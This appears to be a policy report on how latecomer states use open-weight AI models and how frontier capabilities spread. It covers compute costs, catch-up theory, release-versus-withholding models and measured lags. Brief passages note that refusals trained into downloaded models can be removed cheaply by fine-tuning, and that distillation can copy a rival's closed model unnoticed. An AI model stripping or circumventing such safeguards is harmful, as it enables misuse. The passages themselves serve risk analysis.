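# Latecomer states, open-weight models and the international spread of frontier AI capabilities

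## What latecomer states are trying to do

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most countries have no such company, and many of their governments are trying to catch up. They download models that foreign developers have published, buy or rent foreign chips, and in some cases pay for a model of their own. A latecomer state is one that is trying to close the gap between its own developers' models and the most capable ones. Researchers and officials disagree about whether these efforts also speed the spread of dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm if misused, chiefly in cyberattacks or biological weapons.

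### Weights, training and safeguards

An AI model of the kind behind modern chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers set these numbers through training, in which chips adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training a leading model ties up thousands of specialised chips for long periods. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips per user, but it requires them for as long as people use the model. "Compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model.

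Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and outsiders use the model through the developer's service or a licensed host. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which would also require publishing the training data and code. Most "open" models do not meet that standard, so outsiders can use and modify them but cannot rebuild them. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date.

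Modifying a model costs much less than training one. In fine-tuning, a user briefly continues the training on a small set of new examples, such as legal texts in Swahili, which slightly changes the model's weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own R1 model in this way to pass on R1's style of step-by-step reasoning to smaller models that are cheaper to run, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Because distillation requires only a model's answers, it also works on a competitor's closed model if the competitor doesn't notice. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes American companies asking their government to regulate the practice.

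To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse certain requests. If they run the model themselves, they can also monitor what users ask and ban those who ask for malware. Someone who downloads the model gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them by fine-tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that this would cost a few thousand dollars in compute for a recent Chinese model with strong hacking skills. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Developers who regret a release can't undo it, because other people already have copies.

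### Three routes to catching up

Governments usually discuss this as "AI sovereignty", though few mean self-sufficiency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, suggests that "AI agency" better describes what they want, which is the ability to make their own choices in a field that two countries dominate. In practice, governments seek assured access to foreign models and some capacity at home in case that access fails.

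In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

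The cheapest way to catch up is to adapt a downloaded model. A ministry or local company takes published weights, fine-tunes them on local languages and records, and runs the result, which nobody abroad can switch off. But the state has no say in whether the foreign developer publishes a successor, and the adapted model keeps whatever behaviours and flaws came from the original training.

A second route is to buy foreign chips for domestic data centres, or rent time on a cloud company's chips, so that the state can run models at a scale it chooses. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the forms of sovereignty within reach of small and middle powers include control over running models, over how institutions deploy them and over the data that goes into them. Access to the best chips still depends on the United States, which restricts who may buy them through export controls.

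The most ambitious route is to train a model at home. South Korea's government sponsors a "sovereign" model project, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the resulting models, which has 688 billion parameters. Its builders worked out what total size their available compute would support and chose the design to fit. For one design choice, they drew on findings published by the team behind Kimi, a Chinese family of open-weight models. So a home-trained model can still benefit from what foreign developers publish, even when it does not start from foreign weights.

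Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that this last route leads to the frontier for more than a handful of states. They say that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, or about 8 to 43 over three years. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. But a latecomer may not need the frontier. According to the Stanford FSI memo, many national strategies leave unresolved which uses can make do with "good enough" AI and which need the best available.

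### China's double position

China is also a latecomer by this definition, and it is the main supplier to the others. In Luong's comparison, it is far behind the United States in compute. The largest American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year, while China's big cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put AI capital spending in China as a whole at up to $98 billion.

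The gap in capability is much narrower than the gap in spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Leading American developers sell access to their models and keep the weights private, while the leading Chinese developers mostly publish theirs. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) finds that the open-weight models of Meta, Google and Nvidia lag the Chinese ones in coding and multi-step tasks. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

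Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adopted it out of necessity and then presented it as a strength. The answer makes little difference to a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta, because the strongest model it can keep its own copy of is probably Chinese. The company that made the model, or the Chinese government, could stop further releases.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Weights are of no use without chips to run them, and for the largest models the requirement is steep. Take Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights come in a compressed format that uses about 4 bits for each. Eight bits make a byte, so:

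2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes 18 chips. Answering queries takes additional memory.

Kimi K3 has to be loaded in full, even though it uses only part of its weights at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", with weights divided into 896 blocks, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) it uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card puts the active share at 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different blocks.

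In practice, the model needs more than 18 chips. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a walkthrough by a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is larger than the simple estimate because the format stores some extra numbers and not every part of the model is compressed. Going by memory alone, a model of that size would fit on 20 chips. But the software has to split the model into equal shares, and the model's internal dimensions allow that only for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. Sixteen are too few to hold it, so Hyperstack used 32.

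That cluster cost $64 an hour and had room for 49 requests at once, but it was slow, producing about six tokens a second for a single user. Newer chips are much faster. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Moonshot AI itself recommends at least 64 chips for efficient service.

Suppose a government wants to offer the model to its citizens, and 10,000 of them are waiting for an answer at the same moment. At 49 requests per cluster, it would need 205 copies of Hyperstack's set-up, or 6,560 chips, which would cost about $115 million a year to rent. This estimate is too high, perhaps by a lot, because Hyperstack configured its test for a quick start and not for heavy traffic. Even so, a state that wants to put the model in every school and clinic needs a data centre, while a small group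 that wants one working copy for an afternoon can rent it for a few hundred dollars. The shortage of chips therefore holds back the public service much more than it holds back the small group.

### What a catch-up strategy could add to diffusion

Latecomer states rely on open-weight models, which can be dangerous, but this does not mean that these states spread the danger. Suppose that on 1 March a developer publishes a model that can write working cyber attacks, and a criminal gang downloads it that week. In June a government downloads the same model and builds a tax assistant on it. The government's decision did not give the gang the capability any earlier.

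The relevant comparison is between the date a group obtains a dangerous capability if the latecomer pursues its strategy and the date it would have done so otherwise. The two dates are the same if the group already had the capability through public weights, or had a ready substitute such as a rival developer's release or stolen weights. The strategy could change the date through four channels.

Developers may release more open-weight models, and keep releasing them for longer, if foreign governments and companies use them. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption drives improvement, which drives further adoption. Downloads themselves bring in no money, but developers earn from paid access and licences. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also reports that leading Chinese developers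 run at heavy losses with help from state funds, and that China's State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". If that is right, foreign users matter to the policy even when they pay nothing. However, any one small country's contribution to sustaining the releases must be slight.

A latecomer can also publish its own models. This adds danger only if a new model can do something harmful that existing public models cannot, and a state behind the frontier will rarely produce such a model. China is an exception because its releases are the most capable models that others can download, even though they trail the closed American models. A smaller state might become another exception in a narrow field, for example by training a model on specialised biological data.

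Foreign companies, agencies or criminals could also rent time in the data centres, and someone could smuggle the chips to a country that isn't allowed to buy them. But Hyperstack's customers can already rent 32 powerful chips by the hour, so a new data centre adds to the danger mainly if it serves customers whom existing providers would turn away, or if nobody checks who the customers are.

The last channel is people, because an engineer who has learned to fine-tune and run large models for a national programme can take those skills to another employer or country. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that experts tend to move where the rewards and computing infrastructure are best, and argue that this erodes export controls over time. The same engineers can also defend a hospital's network, and governments usually train them for that kind of work.

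The answer also depends on who receives the capability. States have money, staff and patience, so chips and trained people may help a hostile government more than another download would. In its work on China, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes the state's own use of AI from the spread of Chinese systems to others through open release and low prices. Criminal and terrorist groups have fewer resources and gain more from anything ready to use. Careless operators mean no harm but can still cause it. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear, and advises users to set explicit limits. A power company that ignores that advice creates a hazard even without an attacker. The latecomer's strategy contributes quite directly to this risk because its purpose is to put models to work in more places.

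It helps to distinguish availability from depth of use, which is how widely and intensively people use a technology once they can get it. Kimi K3 became available to every country on the same day, but depth of use has since varied with countries' chips, electricity, skills and money. Deeper use brings most of the benefits, and also the accidents. It is also harder to observe than availability. Public model libraries count downloads, but a company can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The House committee found that this made much of the American use of Chinese models hard to track.

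## What theory predicts about catching up and withholding

Long before open-weight AI models existed, economists were studying why some poor countries catch up with rich ones while others fall further behind. Their theories give reasons to expect a latecomer to move fast and reasons to expect it to stay behind. Newer economic models describe what happens when leaders withhold a technology, and who then has to wait for it.

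### The advantages of backwardness

The idea that arriving late can be an advantage goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) only partly accepted Karl Marx's claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. A latecomer can adopt methods that others paid to invent, so it may grow faster than the leaders did at the same stage, but it often needs different institutions to do so. In the nineteenth century, for example, German industry got much of its capital from large banks, which English industry had hardly needed.

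*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains where the extra speed comes from. Suppose two countries each replace a twenty-year-old machine with the best one now available. The leader's old machine was the best of its day, so the leader gains twenty years of technical progress. The follower's was already fifteen years out of date when bought, so the follower gains thirty-five. This extra gain shrinks as the follower catches up. Among 16 industrial countries, those with the lowest productivity in 1950 mostly grew fastest over the next three decades, although this sample leaves out every country that never industrialised.

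Abramovitz thought that followers could catch up only if they had enough "social capability", which covers education, experience of running large organisations, banks that can finance them, and openness to new firms. On his account, a country is best placed to grow fast when it is technologically backward but socially advanced. He admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it", so social capability can be used to explain almost any outcome afterwards. For AI it presumably includes engineers, reliable electricity and officials who can tell whether a system works, and a country that lacks these will get little from public weights.

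Perez and Soete (1988), in *Catching up in technology*, argued that the cost of entering an industry changes over the life of its technology. A newcomer to a mature industry faces rivals with decades of experience and has to match their scale. When a technology is new, nobody has much experience, the first plants are small, and much of the knowledge is still in universities and journals, where outsiders can get it. Perez and Soete called these periods windows of opportunity. For training frontier models, the window seems to be closing, since costs multiply every year. Building products on existing models is a younger business and needs much less capital.

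Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of technology that earlier adopters went through, sometimes overtaking them. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models a leader that loses its place because of its own success. Two countries, called Britain and America, have equal workforces and make food and manufactured goods. A country's factories become more productive as it gains manufacturing experience, which does not spread to the other country. Britain starts ahead, so it specialises in manufacturing and pulls further ahead. If 60 per cent of the world's spending goes on manufactured goods, British wages settle at 1.5 times American wages (0.6/0.4).

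Then a new technology arrives that will outperform the old one once firms have experience with it. At first it is less productive than the method British factories already use, so no British firm adopts it. American firms pay lower wages, so they can use it at a profit as long as it is at least two-thirds as productive as the British method. American factories improve by using it and eventually overtake British ones. British firms make no mistake at any point, because a firm that switched early would bear the cost of learning while its competitors shared the benefit.

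Brezis and colleagues list the conditions for leapfrogging. The wage gap must be large, the new technology must look poor to experienced producers but eventually prove much better, and experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one. AI fits these conditions badly. The software and cloud companies that led the previous generation of computing adopted it early, and their data centres and engineers gave them a head start. Low wages also help little when the main cost of training is chips. A latecomer could still leapfrog in the use of AI, for example if its health service has no old records system to protect, but the theory gives little reason to expect one to overtake the leading developers this way.

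### Copying a weapon and copying a file

These theories mostly assume that followers can copy. Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons had become much harder to copy. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite foreign investment, trade and a huge espionage effort.

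The explanation is complexity. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one of them, such as a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter, can bring the aircraft down. Engineers and workers learn much of how to avoid such flaws through experience, and this tacit knowledge never appears in a blueprint. In an interview for *The Diplomat* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but that its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

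In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote a line by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". This argument hardly applies to running a model that someone else has trained, because the model's weights are completely written down in a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. It applies much better to making the next model, which takes experience in preparing data and keeping large training runs stable, and better still to manufacturing the chips. A state that relies on downloads gets finished models for free, but downloading them doesn't give it the ability to make its own.

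This is only partly reassuring for dangerous capabilities, because the need for tacit knowledge makes it hard for a latecomer to create a new capability but does little to stop anyone from using one that a developer has already published.

### How a short lag can hide a widening gap

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to a given group. People often treat a short lag as proof that a follower is keeping up, which a model from the 1960s shows to be wrong. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner. They wrote T for the level of technology that would prevail if every new method spread instantly, and A for the level that people actually use. The follower closes the gap at a speed proportional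 to its size:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here φ (phi) measures how quickly the follower absorbs new methods, and it rises with education. The frontier T grows exponentially at rate λ (lambda). A follower that is far behind grows faster than the frontier, which narrows the relative gap and slows the follower down, until both grow at the same rate. At that point the follower's growth, φ(T − A), equals λA, and rearranging gives the follower's level as a share of the frontier:

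A/T = φ/(φ + λ)

The lag follows from this ratio. If the follower is now where the frontier was w years ago, then A/T must also equal e^(−λw), so:

w = ln(1 + λ/φ)/λ

If φ = 3 a year and λ = 1 a year, the frontier multiplies by about 2.7 every year, and the follower sits at 75 per cent of the frontier, about 3.5 months behind. If λ rises to 2, the frontier multiplies by about 7.4 a year. The lag falls to 3.1 months, but the follower drops to 60 per cent of the frontier because the frontier grows more during each month of delay. The lag in this model never exceeds 1/φ, which here is four months, however fast the frontier moves.

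So the measured lags between open-weight and closed models can't alone show whether latecomers are holding their position. To get back to 75 per cent after the speed-up, the follower would have to double φ to 6. This reasoning led Nelson and Phelps to their main conclusion, that education yields a higher return when technology advances faster. It also supports spending on engineers and data centres in a latecomer state.

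In the original model, T and A measure how much technology adds to the productivity of labour, so it makes sense to say that one is 60 per cent of the other. Scores on an AI test can't be compared this way, because a system with 60 per cent of the top score may be useless or nearly as good as the best. The model also takes the growth of the frontier as given, so it leaves out one way a latecomer could speed up diffusion, which is to give developers a reason to release more models.

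In Nelson and Phelps's version, the follower's growth rate has no upper limit, so a follower that falls far enough behind will always start to catch up. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, considered a gloomier alternative in which distant technologies are hard to adopt, perhaps because they don't suit local conditions. A follower that invents nothing itself then grows at a rate of c(1 − A/T), which can never exceed c, and its long-run share of the frontier is 1 − λ/c. With c = 3, the same speed-up from λ = 1 to λ = 2 cuts the follower's share from 67 per cent to 33 and lengthens its lag from 4.9 months to 6.6. If λ reaches 3, the share shrinks towards zero.

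Data on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 supported this version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of those did fall further behind. This was not a true forecast, because they had fitted the model to the same period. For AI, Nelson and Phelps's equation probably describes access to weights better, since a download is no harder for a country that is far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel's alternative seems to describe depth of use better, because a ministry without engineers or chips can't do much with a better model.

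### Cheaper training spreads capabilities and extends the lead

Countries can also catch up because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of spending on training compute. Each dollar buys more performance over time, as chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

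As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that costs fall tenfold a year and that some capability would cost $10 billion to train today. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model gets there in one year, a company with $10 million in three, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in six. By the time the hobbyist arrives, the leading developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost 100,000 times as much as the hobbyist's. The wait between any two of them is:

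wait = ln(ratio of their budgets)/ln(factor by which costs fall each year)

By this formula, each tenfold increase in a latecomer's budget for chips saves it only one year at the assumed rate. The 33-fold gap in compute between the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025 would give a lag of about a year and a half if training costs fell tenfold a year, but the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by only about four months. Either costs fall much faster than that or, more likely, developers also gain capabilities by means other than their own training.

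Pilz and colleagues discuss several such routes because their basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, leaders have raised their spending and increasingly keep their discoveries secret, both of which widen the gap. Theft and espionage can narrow it. So can publishing a model's weights, because anyone with enough chips to run the model can then use it without waiting until they can train their own.

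Large developers can use their lead to protect others for a while, by finding and repairing software flaws with a stronger model before others find them with weaker ones. This works less well in fields that favour the attacker. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a very good protein model can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Biology is also an exception to the rule that large spenders reach new capabilities first. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what was needed for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A latecomer with a modest budget could therefore reach the frontier in such a field.

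### Marginal risk

If capabilities spread anyway, the harm a particular release does depends on what people could already do without it. The risk that the release adds is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based a procedure for judging open-weight releases on it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the procedure's six steps. The assessor describes the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then gives evidence of how much risk the release adds and how hard that risk would be to defend against, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

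Criminals could already write fraudulent emails by hand or with a closed model, and mail filters already catch many of them. An open-weight model that writes them a bit more fluently adds little risk, even if its output looks alarming in a test. Step-by-step help with making a pathogen would add more if nothing comparable were available. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to published studies in 2024, they found that the research was too limited to establish how large the marginal risk was. They also found that people who disagreed had often been looking at different steps of the procedure.

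Marginal risk can mislead policymakers. If two developers release similar models a week apart, each can truthfully say that its model added almost no risk beyond the other's. A long series of releases can also add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds only a little.

### Who has to wait

Kapoor and colleagues compare a release with what people could already do, but people differ greatly in what they can access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference mathematically. When a developer withholds a model, people with another route to a similar capability lose little, while everyone else has to wait.

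The theoretical model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed AI model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders, who include hospital technicians and the volunteers who maintain free software, are scattered. The developer can keep its AI model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them immediately, with safeguards or with almost none.

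Commey assumes that the time each group needs to find a substitute is random, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. A group with rate λ (which earlier stood for the growth of the frontier) waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey also assumes that the groups' waiting times are independent, that access is all or nothing, that a substitute counts only if it is good enough for the task, and that the developer does what it has announced.

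Publishing a model gives everyone access at once, so it increases a group's probability of having access after t years by the probability that the group would otherwise still be waiting. Commey's illustrative rates of gaining access without publication are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the position after one year is as follows.

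| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Expected access added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | Never find one | 0% | 1 |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for the adversaries whom the developer most wants to keep out. Commey proves that, if the model is equally useful to both groups, this holds at every date as long as adversaries find substitutes faster. Whenever they do, adversaries also keep a larger share of their access under withholding than defenders do, measured over the whole period. With future access discounted at 35 per cent a year, adversaries get 73 per cent of the access they would have had under release, and defenders get 67 per cent.

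The rates are assumptions, and other choices can reverse the result. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries are slow (0.2 a year) and defenders fast (1.5), and release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. In another, adversaries are four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, who again gain more from its release.

The assumption of independent waiting times fits latecomer states particularly badly. They get strong models mainly when a foreign developer publishes one, which everyone can then download on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the theoretical model can't represent such shared events. As more substitutes arrive this way, the difference between the groups shrinks, and it matters less whether any one developer withholds.

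### Why faster adversaries do not settle the question

Even where Commey's assumptions hold, the gains in the table don't show that release is better, because they measure access and not the benefit or harm that results from it. Suppose a unit of access for defenders prevents as much harm as a unit for sophisticated adversaries causes. The defenders' gain of 0.50 then exceeds the adversaries' 0.39 by 0.11. But release also gives opportunists a full unit of access. If that unit causes even an eighth as much harm as a unit for sophisticated adversaries, release is the worse choice, and a mistaken release can't be undone.

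Commey works out how fast adversaries would have to be for release to win. In a simple version where harm rises in proportion to capability, let θ (theta) be the net loss from release if adversaries had no other route, divided by all the harm that they would do with the capability from the first day. With discount rate ρ (rho), release is better once the adversaries' rate satisfies:

λ > ρθ/(1 − θ)

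If ρ is 0.35 and θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.9, adversaries would have to find a substitute in under four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, no speed is enough, because release does at least as much harm as good even without counting what sophisticated adversaries gain. So the argument that "the bad actors will get it anyway" can succeed only if the benefits of release to defenders and ordinary users exceed the harm from opportunists and the irreversible losses.

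A more elaborate version compares all four policies by computer over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model on the developer's servers in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are not probabilities. The share for keeping the model on the developer's servers rose to 32.3 per cent when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 7.7 per cent with narrower ranges. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove safeguards, but publishing with them still did well because they deter some casual misuse.

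The results also change if people need time to put published weights to use. At Commey's baseline values, publishing at once with safeguards beats a head start only when defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. This condition is hard for a latecomer state to meet, since a public service usually takes longer to set up than a single working copy. A programme that buys chips and trains staff in advance would shorten the delay, an advantage of catch-up strategies that simple comparisons of access leave out.

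Commey lists the measurements needed to replace the model's assumptions with evidence, including how long real adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes and how much harm opportunists would do. None of these measurements has been made, so the model is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for choosing a policy.

### Using the delay

An older question is whether defenders can use the capability once they have it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway, and more good if an adequate defence exists and people can put it in place. Computer security often meets both conditions. Another hacker may well find the same flaw, and once the software's maker knows about it, the maker can often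 fix it by sending every user a small patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their view of openness from computer security, a favourable case because flaws can often be patched. Many misuses of AI have no comparable fix. A country can't quickly protect its citizens against a new pathogen, and even in computer security, many hospitals and power stations are slow to install patches. They conclude that AI needs its own rules on publication, drawing on lessons from several fields.

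If withholding a capability can only delay its spread, the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Toner bases a strategy on this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishing policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Controls on large stocks of chips can plausibly affect who trains the most advanced models. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper until it runs on home computers, and a government trying to contain it forever would have to monitor more and more people with less and less success.

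Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These controls were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

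Toner instead proposes using the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Developers can allow more time for this by holding back the weights of their most capable models for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation begins before the first model has them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view, partly because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

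Commey's model gives a rough estimate of how much defenders can prepare during a delay of a few months. Suppose selected defenders get a model four months before its public release, and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year. If defenders need about five months on average to protect their systems, they finish before both the adversaries and the public release about half the time. If they need two years, which may be more realistic for a hospital or a water company, the chance is about 13 per cent. A longer delay helps less when adversaries are quick. If adversaries need three months on average, defenders who need two years finish first only one time in nine, even with an unlimited head start.

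The Nelson–Phelps arithmetic makes this more worrying. When the frontier advances faster, the lag in months barely changes but covers more new capability, so defenders have more to prepare for in about the same time. Toner concedes that very fast progress could leave too little time, or bring several new threats at once. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

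## How many months open-weight models trail the frontier

One common measure of how far an open-weight model trails the frontier is the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model to score as high on the same test. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached in September 2024, so it was 4.3 months behind on those tests. The other common measure is the gap in points between the best open-weight and the best closed model on the same day. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 60 points and the two best open-weight models have 54 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

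The lag in months depends on how one matches open-weight models to closed ones. Closed models improve in jumps, and an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group's releases and measure the distance between the lines, but concedes that this can hide a sudden change of pace.

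### Combining many tests into one scale

Single tests wear out quickly. As Ho, Denain and colleagues point out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0 per cent, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100, so a test can rank models only while they are somewhere in between. Their method for joining tests together, which they set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty D, and assumes that:

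expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the recorded scores at once. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Suppose a is 0.1. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, a model with 150 points should score 50 per cent and one with 158 points should score 69 per cent. On an easy benchmark of difficulty 120, the same models should score 95 and 98 per cent, which hardly separates them. Epoch therefore learns more about the best models from hard benchmarks.

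Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios aren't. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that was good only at biology could therefore be dangerous even if its score put it years behind the frontier.

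### From three months to four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

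The four-month estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

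The gap in points suggests that a lag of six months is closer to the truth. The gap averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, because the earlier estimate was very uncertain and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two.

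The lag is longer when measured between countries. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag between countries is probably longer partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open-weight models.

Epoch AI's newer estimates cover narrower skills. *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work, gives a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had found a cyber lag of four to seven months. Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the general gap in July. It rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

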